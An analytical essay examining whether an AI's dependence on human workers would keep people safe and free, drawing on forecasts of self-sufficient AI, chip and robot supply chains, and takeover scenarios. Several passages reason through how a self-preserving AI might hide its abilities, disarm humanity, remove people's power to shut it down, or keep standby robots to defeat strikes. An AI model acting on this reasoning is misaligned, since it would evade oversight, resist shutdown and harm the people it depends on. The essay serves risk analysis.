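A patient AI could live alongside people for centuries and lose almost nothing. But it would also take very small risks seriously. If it lost a billionth of what it could reach with each year of delay, it would be willing to wait 10,000 years to remove a 0.001% chance of failure.

The AI's caution could protect people or endanger them. While it still depended on them, it would want to prevent a nuclear war, as in the shared-interest argument, and it could accept decades of diplomacy. But people might also switch it off, or build another AI that wanted the same galaxies for something else. It could reduce these dangers by earning people's trust, by taking control of every chip factory, or by killing everyone who might oppose it.

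It would hardly matter to the AI whether its plan took ten years or a thousand, so it would choose the plan most likely to succeed, whether or not that plan was peaceful. Suppose that keeping the peace gives the AI a 95% chance of eventually reaching other galaxies. If disarming humanity first would raise this to 97%, even after allowing for resistance, it would disarm humanity. If resistance would instead lower the chance to 90%, it would keep the peace.

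Such an AI would also not need to end its dependence on people quickly, whether or not it then left Earth to them. It could spend a century replacing human workers one factory at a time and lose less than a ten-millionth of what it could eventually reach.

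## How long will AI systems need people to keep them running?

Every large AI system today would stop working if people stopped maintaining it. Estimates of how long this will remain true range from less than ten years to more than a century. Premise 2 of the shared-interest argument (that the AI's survival depends on human civilisation) is therefore much better supported than premise 3 (that the dependence lasts).

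### What keeps a data centre running

Large AI systems run in data centres, buildings full of specialised computer chips. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data centre needs pumps, fans or chillers as well as power, and the chips have to shut down soon after the cooling stops. Technicians replace worn-out parts. Other people run the power stations, deliver the fuel and repair the power lines after storms.

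New chips have the longest supply chain. Factories print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines that do this. According to *The Silicon Leash*, a personal blog post by dnhkng, ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers, and each machine costs $180 million to $380 million. A factory that uses them costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. Globaia's map of the supply chain explains that ASML's machines produce their light by vaporising droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and it traces the silicon back to quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Even a fully staffed chip factory would stop if nobody mined or shipped the quartz.

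Much of the knowledge involved isn't in any manual. Engineers learn from experience and from each other which settings a particular machine needs, and other organisations have found this expertise hard to copy.

### If everyone died today

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, replied that this would be a murder-suicide, because the AI would have killed the people who ran its power stations and made its chips.

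One objection Heninger answers is that a very capable AI could work out how to do all these jobs itself. He accepts that it might, but argues that it couldn't be confident without trying, so an AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce that risk but not remove it, because the jobs also take skill, just as very few people can build a violin even though most have hands capable of it.

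The AI could test its skills beforehand, but Heninger argues that people would notice this much more easily than a lie about its goals, because a chip factory or a private power grid is hard to hide. He adds that people might ask for such a test themselves, for example by asking the AI to design a space probe that copies itself, a request he considers obviously dangerous.

This reply is less reassuring than it seems, because the AI may not need to hide. Companies already want to automate factories and power stations. An AI that helped them would get years of practice in the open, and the companies would pay for the equipment.

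Another objection is that the AI could enslave or persuade the workers it needed until it had learned their skills. Heninger thinks this would be harder than winning over a small group it chose, because the AI would need all the relevant people, who live in many countries and hold different beliefs.

Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. Heninger says an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. He grants that some people kill others and then themselves, so an AI might do the same.

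One reader complained that Heninger hadn't tried to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems, and so had missed obvious ways to reduce them. The reader agreed, though, that an AI would need the Earth to remain habitable for people for some period, and thought the interesting question was how long. Heninger's argument also doesn't remove the danger that an AI might be capable enough to wreck the power grid but not to realise that it would need someone to repair it.

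### A million chips

Heninger puts the lifetime of a GPU, the kind of chip that most AI systems use, at about five to seven years. Suppose an AI runs on one million chips that last six years each, and that their ages are evenly spread. One-sixth of them will wear out every year:

1,000,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 167,000 replacements a year

That is more than 450 chips a day. The number depends on the lifetime we assume.

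| Lifetime of a chip | Replacements needed each year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 333,000 |
| 5 years | 200,000 |
| 6 years | 167,000 |
| 7 years | 143,000 |
| 10 years | 100,000 |

The right row depends partly on what counts as the end of a chip's life. Data centres often retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. An AI that couldn't get new chips would keep using the old ones until they broke, so a lifetime based on normal business practice may be too short for this purpose.

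Suppose the supply of new chips ends completely. If every chip lasts exactly six years, half of them will be working after three years and none after six. If they fail at random with the same average lifetime, about 37% will still work after six years and about 4%, or 36,000 chips, after twenty. A warehouse with a million spares would postpone the decline by about six years. If the AI also found a way to do the same work with half as many chips, it could lose half of them without slowing down.

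The loss of chip factories would weaken an AI over years, but a power cut could stop it the same day. How long it could run without people would depend on which necessity failed first. An AI with its own solar panels and a few thousand competent repair robots might have years to learn how to make chips, while one that relied on the public grid might last only until its backup generators ran out of fuel.

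### Killing everyone takes maintenance too

Vermeer (2025) reached a related conclusion in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article about his team's project. He is a scientist at RAND, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. It examined how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change.

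Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if the AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. The team thought a combination of diseases could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The AI could also make the planet uninhabitable by secretly arranging the production of a few hundred million tons of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide.

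The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep operating without people to support it.

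The fourth requirement arises because the last survivors would be hard to kill. The AI would have to keep acting after society began to collapse, when nobody would be left to run its power stations.

However, an AI that met only the first three requirements could start an extinction attempt and kill billions of people before its power failed. Failing to meet the fourth would prevent it from finishing, whether or not it understood that it depended on people. Under the more ambitious shared-interest argument, the AI would never start, because it would understand that it depends on people.

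### Borrowing what people have built

On the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* to the idea that an AI would have to build its own industry before it could be dangerous. They guess that it could use human infrastructure until it developed something better. For instance, it could use existing robots to build more efficient robot factories, or existing laboratories that make DNA to develop its own biotechnology. They point out that humanity built an industrial civilisation from nothing, while a superintelligence would start with one already in place.

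They also expect the number of AI workers to grow very quickly. A person takes decades to raise and train, but a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025.

Copying an AI adds thinking capacity but not the ability to do physical work. A million copies of an expert on power stations can't tighten a bolt unless they control something that can hold a wrench. The reply also doesn't estimate how long the borrowing would last, and during that time the AI would need the people who operate the infrastructure. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore challenge premise 3 but not premise 2.

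### What counts as self-sufficient?

Ajeya Cotra defines AI as self-sufficient if it could go on maintaining and copying itself even if every human died, which gives forecasters a shared milestone to predict. According to *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a self-sufficient population of AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply, buildings and chips. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Over longer periods it would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, cope with its own pollution, and guard against dangers such as magnetic storms caused by the Sun.

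This is more than survival requires. AIs that could keep a fixed number of computers running for 200 years, but could never build more, would fail the test even though they wouldn't need people during that time.

The definition also depends on how much automation people have installed. An AI might be able to run every power station in the world, but if people were still doing the work by hand when everyone died, it might not be able to build robots in time. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, because it would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten,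 by early 2036.

She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI has become self-sufficient. AIs and robots will do most of the work, but people will still do a few jobs, and it won't be clear how hard those people would be to replace.

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra marks three thresholds in this transition, each defined by what would happen to an industry's output if all the people left. In farming today, losing modern machines would probably cut harvests by well over 90%, while losing people would cut them by 100%, because the tractors would sit idle.

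An industry reaches *adequacy* when its machines can produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the machines would slow it down more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Chess is already past this point, since a person helping a strong chess program can do no better than accept all its moves.

The industry that matters for the shared-interest argument is AI production, which includes chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Just after adequacy, losing all humans might cut its output by 99%. An AI could survive that, but it would still have a strong reason to keep people working. That reason would weaken as the potential loss shrank, and it would disappear at supremacy. Premise 3 could therefore become gradually less true over many years.

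Cotra expects AI research to pass the thresholds first. She thinks it is already close to adequacy and may reach parity a couple of years after that, then supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could learn new skills, including mining, electrical work and chipmaking, from much less data. After that, she expects AI production to depend mainly on putting AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control.

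### Ten years or fifty?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks self-sufficient AI will take far longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Lee's main reason is the record of earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability, repairs and thin profits. Self-driving cars were similar. About ten years ago, Waymo's software was handling 99% of situations correctly,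 but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software. If she is right, better software could make robots already in production useful. Lee puts more weight on the hardware, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, described an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers don't even have sensors that could record the data a robot would need to learn this skill. Others reply that robots can use different senses, just as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

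Robot hands have improved since. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that AgiLink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has made more than 15,000 robot hands and introduced what it calls the first hand with touch sensors over its whole surface. These are the company's claims, and a hand with touch sensors may still break fragile objects. Robots may also manage with worse hands than Lee expects. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, notes that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

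Repair may be the harder problem. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on one charge and needs repairs after a few days. Suppose that factories make three million robots a year and that nobody can repair them. The number of working robots will eventually level off at 15 million if each lasts five years, at three million if each lasts one year, and below 60,000 if each lasts a week. From then on, the factories will only be replacing broken machines.

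Cotra asked whether we should extrapolate robot production, as people do with solar panels, once everyone agrees that the robots are good enough and production is doubling every year. Lee accepted this for manufacturing and cost, but said nobody knows when a robot will become reliable enough for the trend to begin. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

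Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether AIs would need people for their unwritten skills. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, and that an AI would face the same problem. Cotra thinks it might not, because the work is so valuable that companies may already have trained AIs to do it. AIs may also be much better by then at learning unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and experiments, even if they do those jobs badly at first.

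The first reason depends on how much companies would gain. Lee suspects chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, and he doubts they would run much faster without staff. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, can supply, and a shortage of skilled workers makes it hard to build factories elsewhere. Her answer seems strong for chip factories but weaker for the thousands of less profitable industries that supply them, as Collier pointed out. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over those jobs, so this part of her forecast depends on how good the robots will be.

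An AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to show that this is very unlikely. Lee agrees that a sufficiently clever AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might need an entirely new kind of technology that took decades to develop. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird, lands on a branch and heals when damaged.

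The two forecasts differ mostly because Cotra expects general intelligence to solve the practical problems, while Lee expects those problems to take time however intelligent the AI is. The history of robotics supports Lee's view, but past robots were developed without the help of the AIs that Cotra predicts.

### How fast robots are multiplying

Cotra and Lee said they would watch the number of humanoid robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. Production has kept rising quickly, although counts of the total differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collects three counts for the first half of 2026. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports another, and 廖 (2026) gives the highest in *China's humanoid robot shipments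 top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

| Who counted | Humanoid robots shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance, for Chinese makers only | More than 30,000 |
| The head of a Chinese industry body, for China only | More than 40,000 |

Even the lowest count for six months is higher than the estimate for the whole of 2025. But most of these robots don't yet replace workers. Although industrial and commercial customers now account for more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to Smart Analytics figures in An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, the same article says that relatively few robots do work of economic value. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue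 growth*, industry insiders likewise caution that mass production isn't the same as commercial success. AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoid robots in total by September.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The 2026 figures are a small step toward such a rise, but they don't cover how long the robots last or what repairs cost, which were his main concerns.

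Forecasts for 2030 vary widely. Smart Analytics expects robot shipments to grow from about 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, doubling roughly every 16 months. At that rate, annual production would rise from 60,000 to 10 million in about ten years. If production doubled every six months, the same growth would take less than four years. Denain and Rivière warn against trusting the six-month trend, because it started from very few robots and because buyers have mostly wanted them for research or publicity.

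Parts could also limit production. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 *reducers*, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The entire current supply of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus robot, with about 50 motors each, could at least triple the number of reducers needed. However, reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding production.

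Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work and demand for them surged. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The estimate assumes that human engineers and workers do the job, and mostly leaves out robots that build other robots. Robots building robots could speed up production considerably, but only after people had made the first few waves.

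Ordinary factory robots are far more numerous, but their number is growing much more slowly. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number in use rose by 9% in 2025 to 5 million, and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones. The total rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* gives the federation's forecast of 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, about 7% a year, installations would double in ten years.

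Most of the new robots move parts around, tend other machines or weld. This fits Lee's expectation that specialised robots will do 95% to 99% of a job and a person will do the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to a robot that can't walk. The last 1% may matter more for premise 3 than the other 99%, because a factory still depends on people if it needs even one person to unjam a machine.

### A century without help?

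Some estimates are much longer than Cotra's or Lee's. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself in the physical world. They include self-repair, making and replacing hardware, a steady energy supply, finding and processing raw materials, and full self-replication. He concludes that an AI starting from current technology would probably need more than a century to become independent without human help.

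The method is weak. Yamakawa drew up the list in conversation with ChatGPT, then asked language models to rate how hard each technology would be to develop, from 1 (months to several years) to 5 (possibly over a century). He repeated the exercise five times with different models or versions. One run used a version of ChatGPT that had no information from after September 2021.

In four of the runs, the models rated nearly every technology as easier with human help and hardest for AIs alone in space. In the fifth run, Google's Gemini reversed the order and rated most technologies as achievable by AIs alone in space within a few decades. An earlier Gemini run had produced the same order as the other models, so the results conflicted even within one model family. Yamakawa warns against trusting such predictions too much.

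His list also includes things that an AI might not need just to survive, such as the ability to judge actions by human ethical standards, which the models rated among the hardest technologies. Even the four runs that agreed on the order differed on timing. Two gave several decades to a century for an AI on Earth without help to acquire everything except self-replication and the ethical abilities. The other two gave a century or more for many of the technologies.

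Yamakawa's more useful point is that people partly control how long AI depends on them. Judging by the ratings in the four similar runs, AI could acquire many of these technologies in several decades with full human support. People could therefore keep AI dependent for longer by refusing to automate certain jobs, and use its dependence to bargain with it. He notes that an AI that wanted to survive might resist this, so trying to prolong the shared interest could cause a conflict. The commercial pressure that Cotra describes also makes refusing harder, since a company that kept its people in essential jobs could lose business to one that didn't.

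### How many people does an AI need?

An AI's dependence on people can change before it can do without them entirely. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees, but nobody has made a detailed count. Cotra would like researchers to map every stage of AI production, from mines to power stations, record whether people or machines do each task, and track how the number of people changes.

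She asked Lee about a halfway stage in which AI does all the skilled thinking and people supply only the physical labour. These workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do, so it wouldn't need people who already knew how to run a chip factory. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he doubts people would put up with it.

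Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people an advanced AI could manage with. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are in so many places that one person couldn't cover them, even if each required little work. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to fix the machinery when it jams. Other people have to climb telephone poles, fell trees and crawl under buildings to connect cables.

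Cotra thinks the number of people an AI needs matters most for takeover. An AI that needed tens of millions would have to keep a large part of the world cooperating. If it needed only a few thousand or a few hundred, it could rely on people it had coerced or on volunteers who sided with it.

The number of people an AI needs also affects how much of civilisation it has a reason to protect. Fifty million people are about 0.6% of the world's population, but they live in many countries and need food, transport, hospitals and schools that others provide. To keep them working, an AI would have to preserve much of the world economy. If it needed 10,000 people who all lived near one group of mines, power stations and chip factories, it would have little reason to protect anything beyond that area and whatever supplied it.

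## Would an AI that depends on people keep them safe and free?

An AI that depended on people would have good reason to prevent a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. It would have much less reason to protect people it didn't need, and it might want to take away the freedoms that let people switch it off. Premise 4 of the shared-interest argument, that an AI protecting what it depends on would keep people safe and free, is therefore only partly true.

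### Disasters that would harm both

An AI that depended on people would have a selfish reason to prevent wars, pandemics and power grid collapses. Four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, make the most careful version of this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They list the ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting or consuming too much of it, or changing its climate or surroundings. They argue that none of these applies to AI today, because people supply AI with energy and chips instead of competing for them, AI can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build. A superintelligence would presumably recognise that it needs humanity as fundamentally as we need oxygen-producing plants, and try to preserve it.

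Richards and colleagues concede that this would change if machines did all the mining, shipping, chipmaking and construction. A superintelligence might then decide that it no longer needed people. They expect full automation to take a long time, and they think people could intervene at each major step.

An AI that depends on people shares their interest in avoiding disasters, but it has a selfish reason to prevent only those that would affect it. A war between two countries that had none of its data centres or suppliers might have little effect on it. A disease that killed mainly retired people would leave most power stations fully staffed.

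The AI could also prepare for a disaster instead of preventing it, for example by storing spare chips in a buried data centre with its own generators. After a war, most other users of electricity would be gone, so a few surviving power stations might meet its needs for some time.

Finally, an AI that was hiding its abilities might expose itself by stepping in. Suppose it sees a 1% chance that a nuclear war will destroy it this year. It could prevent the war, but there is a 3% chance that people would discover what it had done and delete it. It would be more likely to survive if it stayed hidden.

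### Lovelock's cool planet

James Lovelock, the scientist who developed the theory that Earth regulates itself as a single system called Gaia, thought machines would depend on living things for a different reason. In *Novacene* (2019), he wrote that he expected AI systems, which he called cyborgs, to become the main force on the planet. According to Penguin Random House's summary of *Novacene*, they would think 10,000 times faster than people but would need Gaia to protect them from the increasing heat of the Sun. Since Gaia depends on organic life, the machines would have to preserve that life. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene* quotes his conclusion that there would be no war between humans and machines "because we need each other. Gaia will keep the peace".

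If Lovelock was right, an AI would still depend on living things long after robots had replaced every electrician. His version would therefore defend premise 3 (that the dependence lasts, or is not worth ending) against the usual objection about automation.

But it doesn't support premise 4, because forests and plankton can help cool the planet without people. Lovelock didn't expect people to remain in charge. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he thought cyborgs might keep people as pets and exhibit live humans much as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. Krzanowski's review essay *Novacene* (2021) describes Lovelock's cyborgs as eventually ruling the Earth.

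The machines might not need forests forever either. The Economist notes that they would probably also cool the planet in other ways. With enough mirrors between the Earth and the Sun, they might be able to do without living things, and an AI that had moved into space wouldn't need a cool Earth at all.

The Sun is also a distant threat, since it brightens by only about 10% every billion years. Greenhouse gases, which people emit, will matter far more over the next few centuries. A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* observed that wiping out humanity would cut these emissions to zero instantly. That would be a terrible solution for an AI that still needed people to run its power stations, and it would do better to promote clean energy. Once it could run the stations itself, its interest in a cool planet would no longer give it a reason to protect people and might even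 give it a reason to get rid of them.

In *Book review of Novacene*, Mustoe adds that the future Lovelock describes depends on people not destroying the Earth before the machines arrive. Until then, protecting the climate is up to people.

### Some workers, not everyone

An AI that depends on human labour needs enough people to do certain jobs, not all eight billion. It has no direct use for a retired teacher in a village far from any mine or data centre.

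The best answer is that these workers rely on everyone else, so an AI that needed tens of millions of them would have to preserve much of the world economy. Its chip factories would also need new engineers in 20 years, and nobody knows which of today's children will be good at the job.

An AI that depends on people would have reason to protect many of them, but only as far as their welfare affects the work it needs done. A mining company in a remote valley may build houses, a school and a clinic because it can't otherwise attract miners. It has no such reason to build a clinic in the next valley, and it may close the one it has when the ore runs out. Similarly, an AI might fund excellent hospitals around a chip factory while diverting a distant city's water supply to cool a data centre.

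### People as a threat

The people who maintain an AI can also turn it off, and the technicians it needs most are often best placed to do so. The commenter who raised the point about emissions argues that any AI that kept free humans around would face an existential threat and would need a very good reason to accept it.

One answer is that attacking people would be even more dangerous for the AI. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* predicts that if an AI set out to exterminate humanity, millions of people would destroy computers, networks and robots, while others would retreat to islands and mountains and prepare for generations of guerrilla war.

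*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference, and that there is no reason to expect people and AI to be different. But an AI that could permanently disarm people would have an option that two animals avoiding a fight usually lack.

Both answers are good reasons for an AI not to start a war of extermination. They are weaker reasons for it to leave people free, because it could reduce the threat from them without killing anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI that leaves people free has a 2% chance of being destroyed each year. Monitoring every AI laboratory and controlling every data centre's power switch would cut that chance to 0.5%, but people's resistance to the controls would raise it again. The AI would still gain from the controls if resistance added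 1 percentage point, for a total of 1.5%, but not if it added 3, for a total of 3.5%.

Most freedoms would make little difference to this calculation, because people don't threaten the AI by choosing their own careers, marrying whom they like or travelling where they please. The AI would mainly have reason to remove people's power to shut it down, build competing AIs and elect governments that might do either. Those powers are central to self-government, so people could lose control of their future while their daily lives hardly changed.

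The same commenter thinks AIs would have more reason to live alongside us if we offered them rights and partnership instead of what the commenter calls slavery. An AI that expected such an agreement to be kept would have less to fear from people's freedom, though it would still have to trust every future government to honour the agreement.

### Useful but not free

An AI could need people and still treat them terribly. The essayist who proposed the shared-interest argument used livestock as a hopeful example, but the commenter points out that farmers kill male chicks from egg-laying breeds at birth because they will never lay eggs, and breed some turkeys so heavy that they can't stand. An AI might similarly breed people to be good with their hands and clever enough to repair it, but not clever enough to resist.

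An AI that relied on human skill would have a reason to treat skilled people well. A turkey doesn't have to think well for the farmer to profit from it, but an engineer has to notice faults, solve unfamiliar problems and tell others about mistakes. Fear and resentment make engineers less likely to do these things, and an unwilling engineer can sabotage a machine in ways that are hard to detect.

History gives this answer some support. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They think this need helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations.

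However, an AI's need for skilled people is only loosely connected to their freedom. Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber while he was Stalin's prisoner, so coercion can extract even highly skilled work. An AI may also stop needing people's skill well before it stops needing their labour. If it could tell workers what to do through earpieces, as in the halfway stage that Cotra and Lee discussed, it would depend on their physical work but not their judgement. People would then be more like livestock, and the AI would lose its best reason to leave them free.

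The AI might not need much force. The Mercatus Center expects an AI that wanted to survive to be "a cruel optimizer—not a perfect destroyer" and to domesticate people much as people domesticated wolves. It might reward those who helped it, and many people would embrace it as long as any harm fell on someone else. *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* describes a near future in which law-abiding people travel in robotaxis and private autonomous aircraft, while airlines, taxis and banks refuse to serve growing lists of dissidents, aggressive protesters and their families.

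Most people in such a society might be safe and content, and would have a personal stake in keeping the AI running. This would make the AI more secure than if it openly enslaved them. It would look after people, as the essayist predicts, but they would be unable to change the system.

### A reason to end the dependence

An AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to stop depending on people, even if they had always been reliable, because anyone who controls its electricity has power over it.

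Independence is expensive, though. An AI might find it much cheaper to earn money online and pay its electricity bill than to build enough robots to do the mining, trucking and repairs. Similarly, many countries spend decades importing food they could grow themselves because importing it costs less.

This gives an AI a good reason to keep buying what people sell, but a weaker reason to stay dependent on them. A hospital buys electricity from the grid but keeps a backup generator so that a power cut doesn't endanger its patients. An AI could likewise keep employing human technicians while making sure that enough robots could take over in an emergency.

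People would lose bargaining power as soon as those robots were ready, even if they kept their jobs for years afterwards. If the technicians at every data centre went on strike today, they could stop the AI within days, but an AI with standby robots could keep running until they gave up.

The AI's reason to protect people could weaken before it stopped needing them, once it believed that it could become self-sufficient without their help. For example, if it had ten years' worth of spare chips and a working power supply, it might be confident that it could learn to make more chips in time. If it was wrong, both it and the people would suffer.

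An AI would want independence more if it feared people more or could replace them more easily. Commercial automation would make replacing them easier. The motive behind premise 3 would last only if depending on people remained easier than the alternatives, even as those improved.

### Depending on nature and damaging it

People can't breathe without the oxygen that plants produce, but they still clear forests, so Richards and colleagues' comparison between people and plants is less reassuring than it first appears. The commenter on *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* points out that we know we depend on nature, know that we are causing a mass extinction, and continue anyway for short-term gain.

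We manage forests badly partly because the benefits and harms fall on different people at different times. A logging company gets the money this year, while the damage spreads across the world over decades. A single AI with a lasting goal would itself face the later damage from its actions and would have a reason to consider it now, so it might manage its human workforce far better than we manage forests.

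But people also damage nature because they can lose much of it before they notice any harm to themselves. Clearing one forest doesn't make anyone short of breath. Similarly, an AI could neglect or mistreat millions of people without losing any electricity. Even perfect foresight would not give it a selfish reason to stop.

The commenter also argues that an AI that treated its human partners generously might fear losing to a more ruthless AI. They compare this to indigenous communities, many of which lived in balance with nature but tended to be outcompeted and exploited by communities that didn't.

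### Many AIs, one power grid

Suppose 100 AIs owned by rival companies share one power grid, and all of them would suffer if it failed. During a heatwave, each can ignore a request to use less electricity. Ignoring it gains that AI 3 units but causes 100 units of damage, split equally among all 100 AIs. Each AI gains 3 and loses 1 from its own decision, so it ignores the request. If all of them do this, each gains 3 and loses 100.

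More generally, if an action brings an AI a gain of g, causes total damage of c, and n AIs share the damage equally, the action pays for that AI when:

g > c / n

With the figures above, each AI would save electricity if there were 33 of them, but would ignore the request if there were 34. A single AI would bear all the damage, so it would have much more reason to save. The same reasoning applies to people's health, education and trust if many AIs rely on the same population. An AI that paid to train nurses would bear the whole cost but share the benefits with its rivals.

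AIs might be better than people at solving this problem. They could agree on rules, inspect one another's records, and punish any AI that broke an agreement. Copies of one AI with the same goal might not compete at all. The agents that broke into Hugging Face sometimes sacrificed their own runs for the group, so cooperation between AIs is at least possible. But AIs that cooperated well enough to protect the grid might also cooperate against people.

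Competition between AIs could help people for a while. If several AIs needed the same skilled technicians, each would have to offer good conditions to attract them, as employers do when workers are scarce. The Mercatus Center imagines an AI creating several others that each find and reward their own human partners. But the first AI to replace its technicians with cheap robots could gain an advantage, and the others would then have to do the same or fall behind.

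Shared infrastructure can also spread a failure that nobody wanted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that essential institutions that depend on the same AI models or decision systems may fail together. An AI's wish to avoid a disaster doesn't help if it can't see that its own small decision is contributing to one.

### Losing influence while everything works

People could lose control of civilisation even if no AI wanted to take it from them. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*. In effect, they apply the shared-interest argument to economies and governments. They argue that these systems have served people fairly well largely because the systems couldn't function without people. If AI takes over the work, that reason disappears.

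In the US economy, workers receive about 60% of output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. A shop sells coffee because customers want it, and customers can pay because someone employs them. If companies come to prefer AI labour, most people will lose their main source of income, and companies will have less reason to produce what those people want. Competition would also push firms to give up human oversight. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so people could be doing well shortly before they lost their economic role.

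Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and can stay in power by sharing the money with elites and the army. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position. It could also use AI for policing, and an AI police force might never refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins its followers usually declines with them, which limits how much harm it can do. If AIs could keep spreading the ideology, it might survive even after destroying its human followers.

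Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

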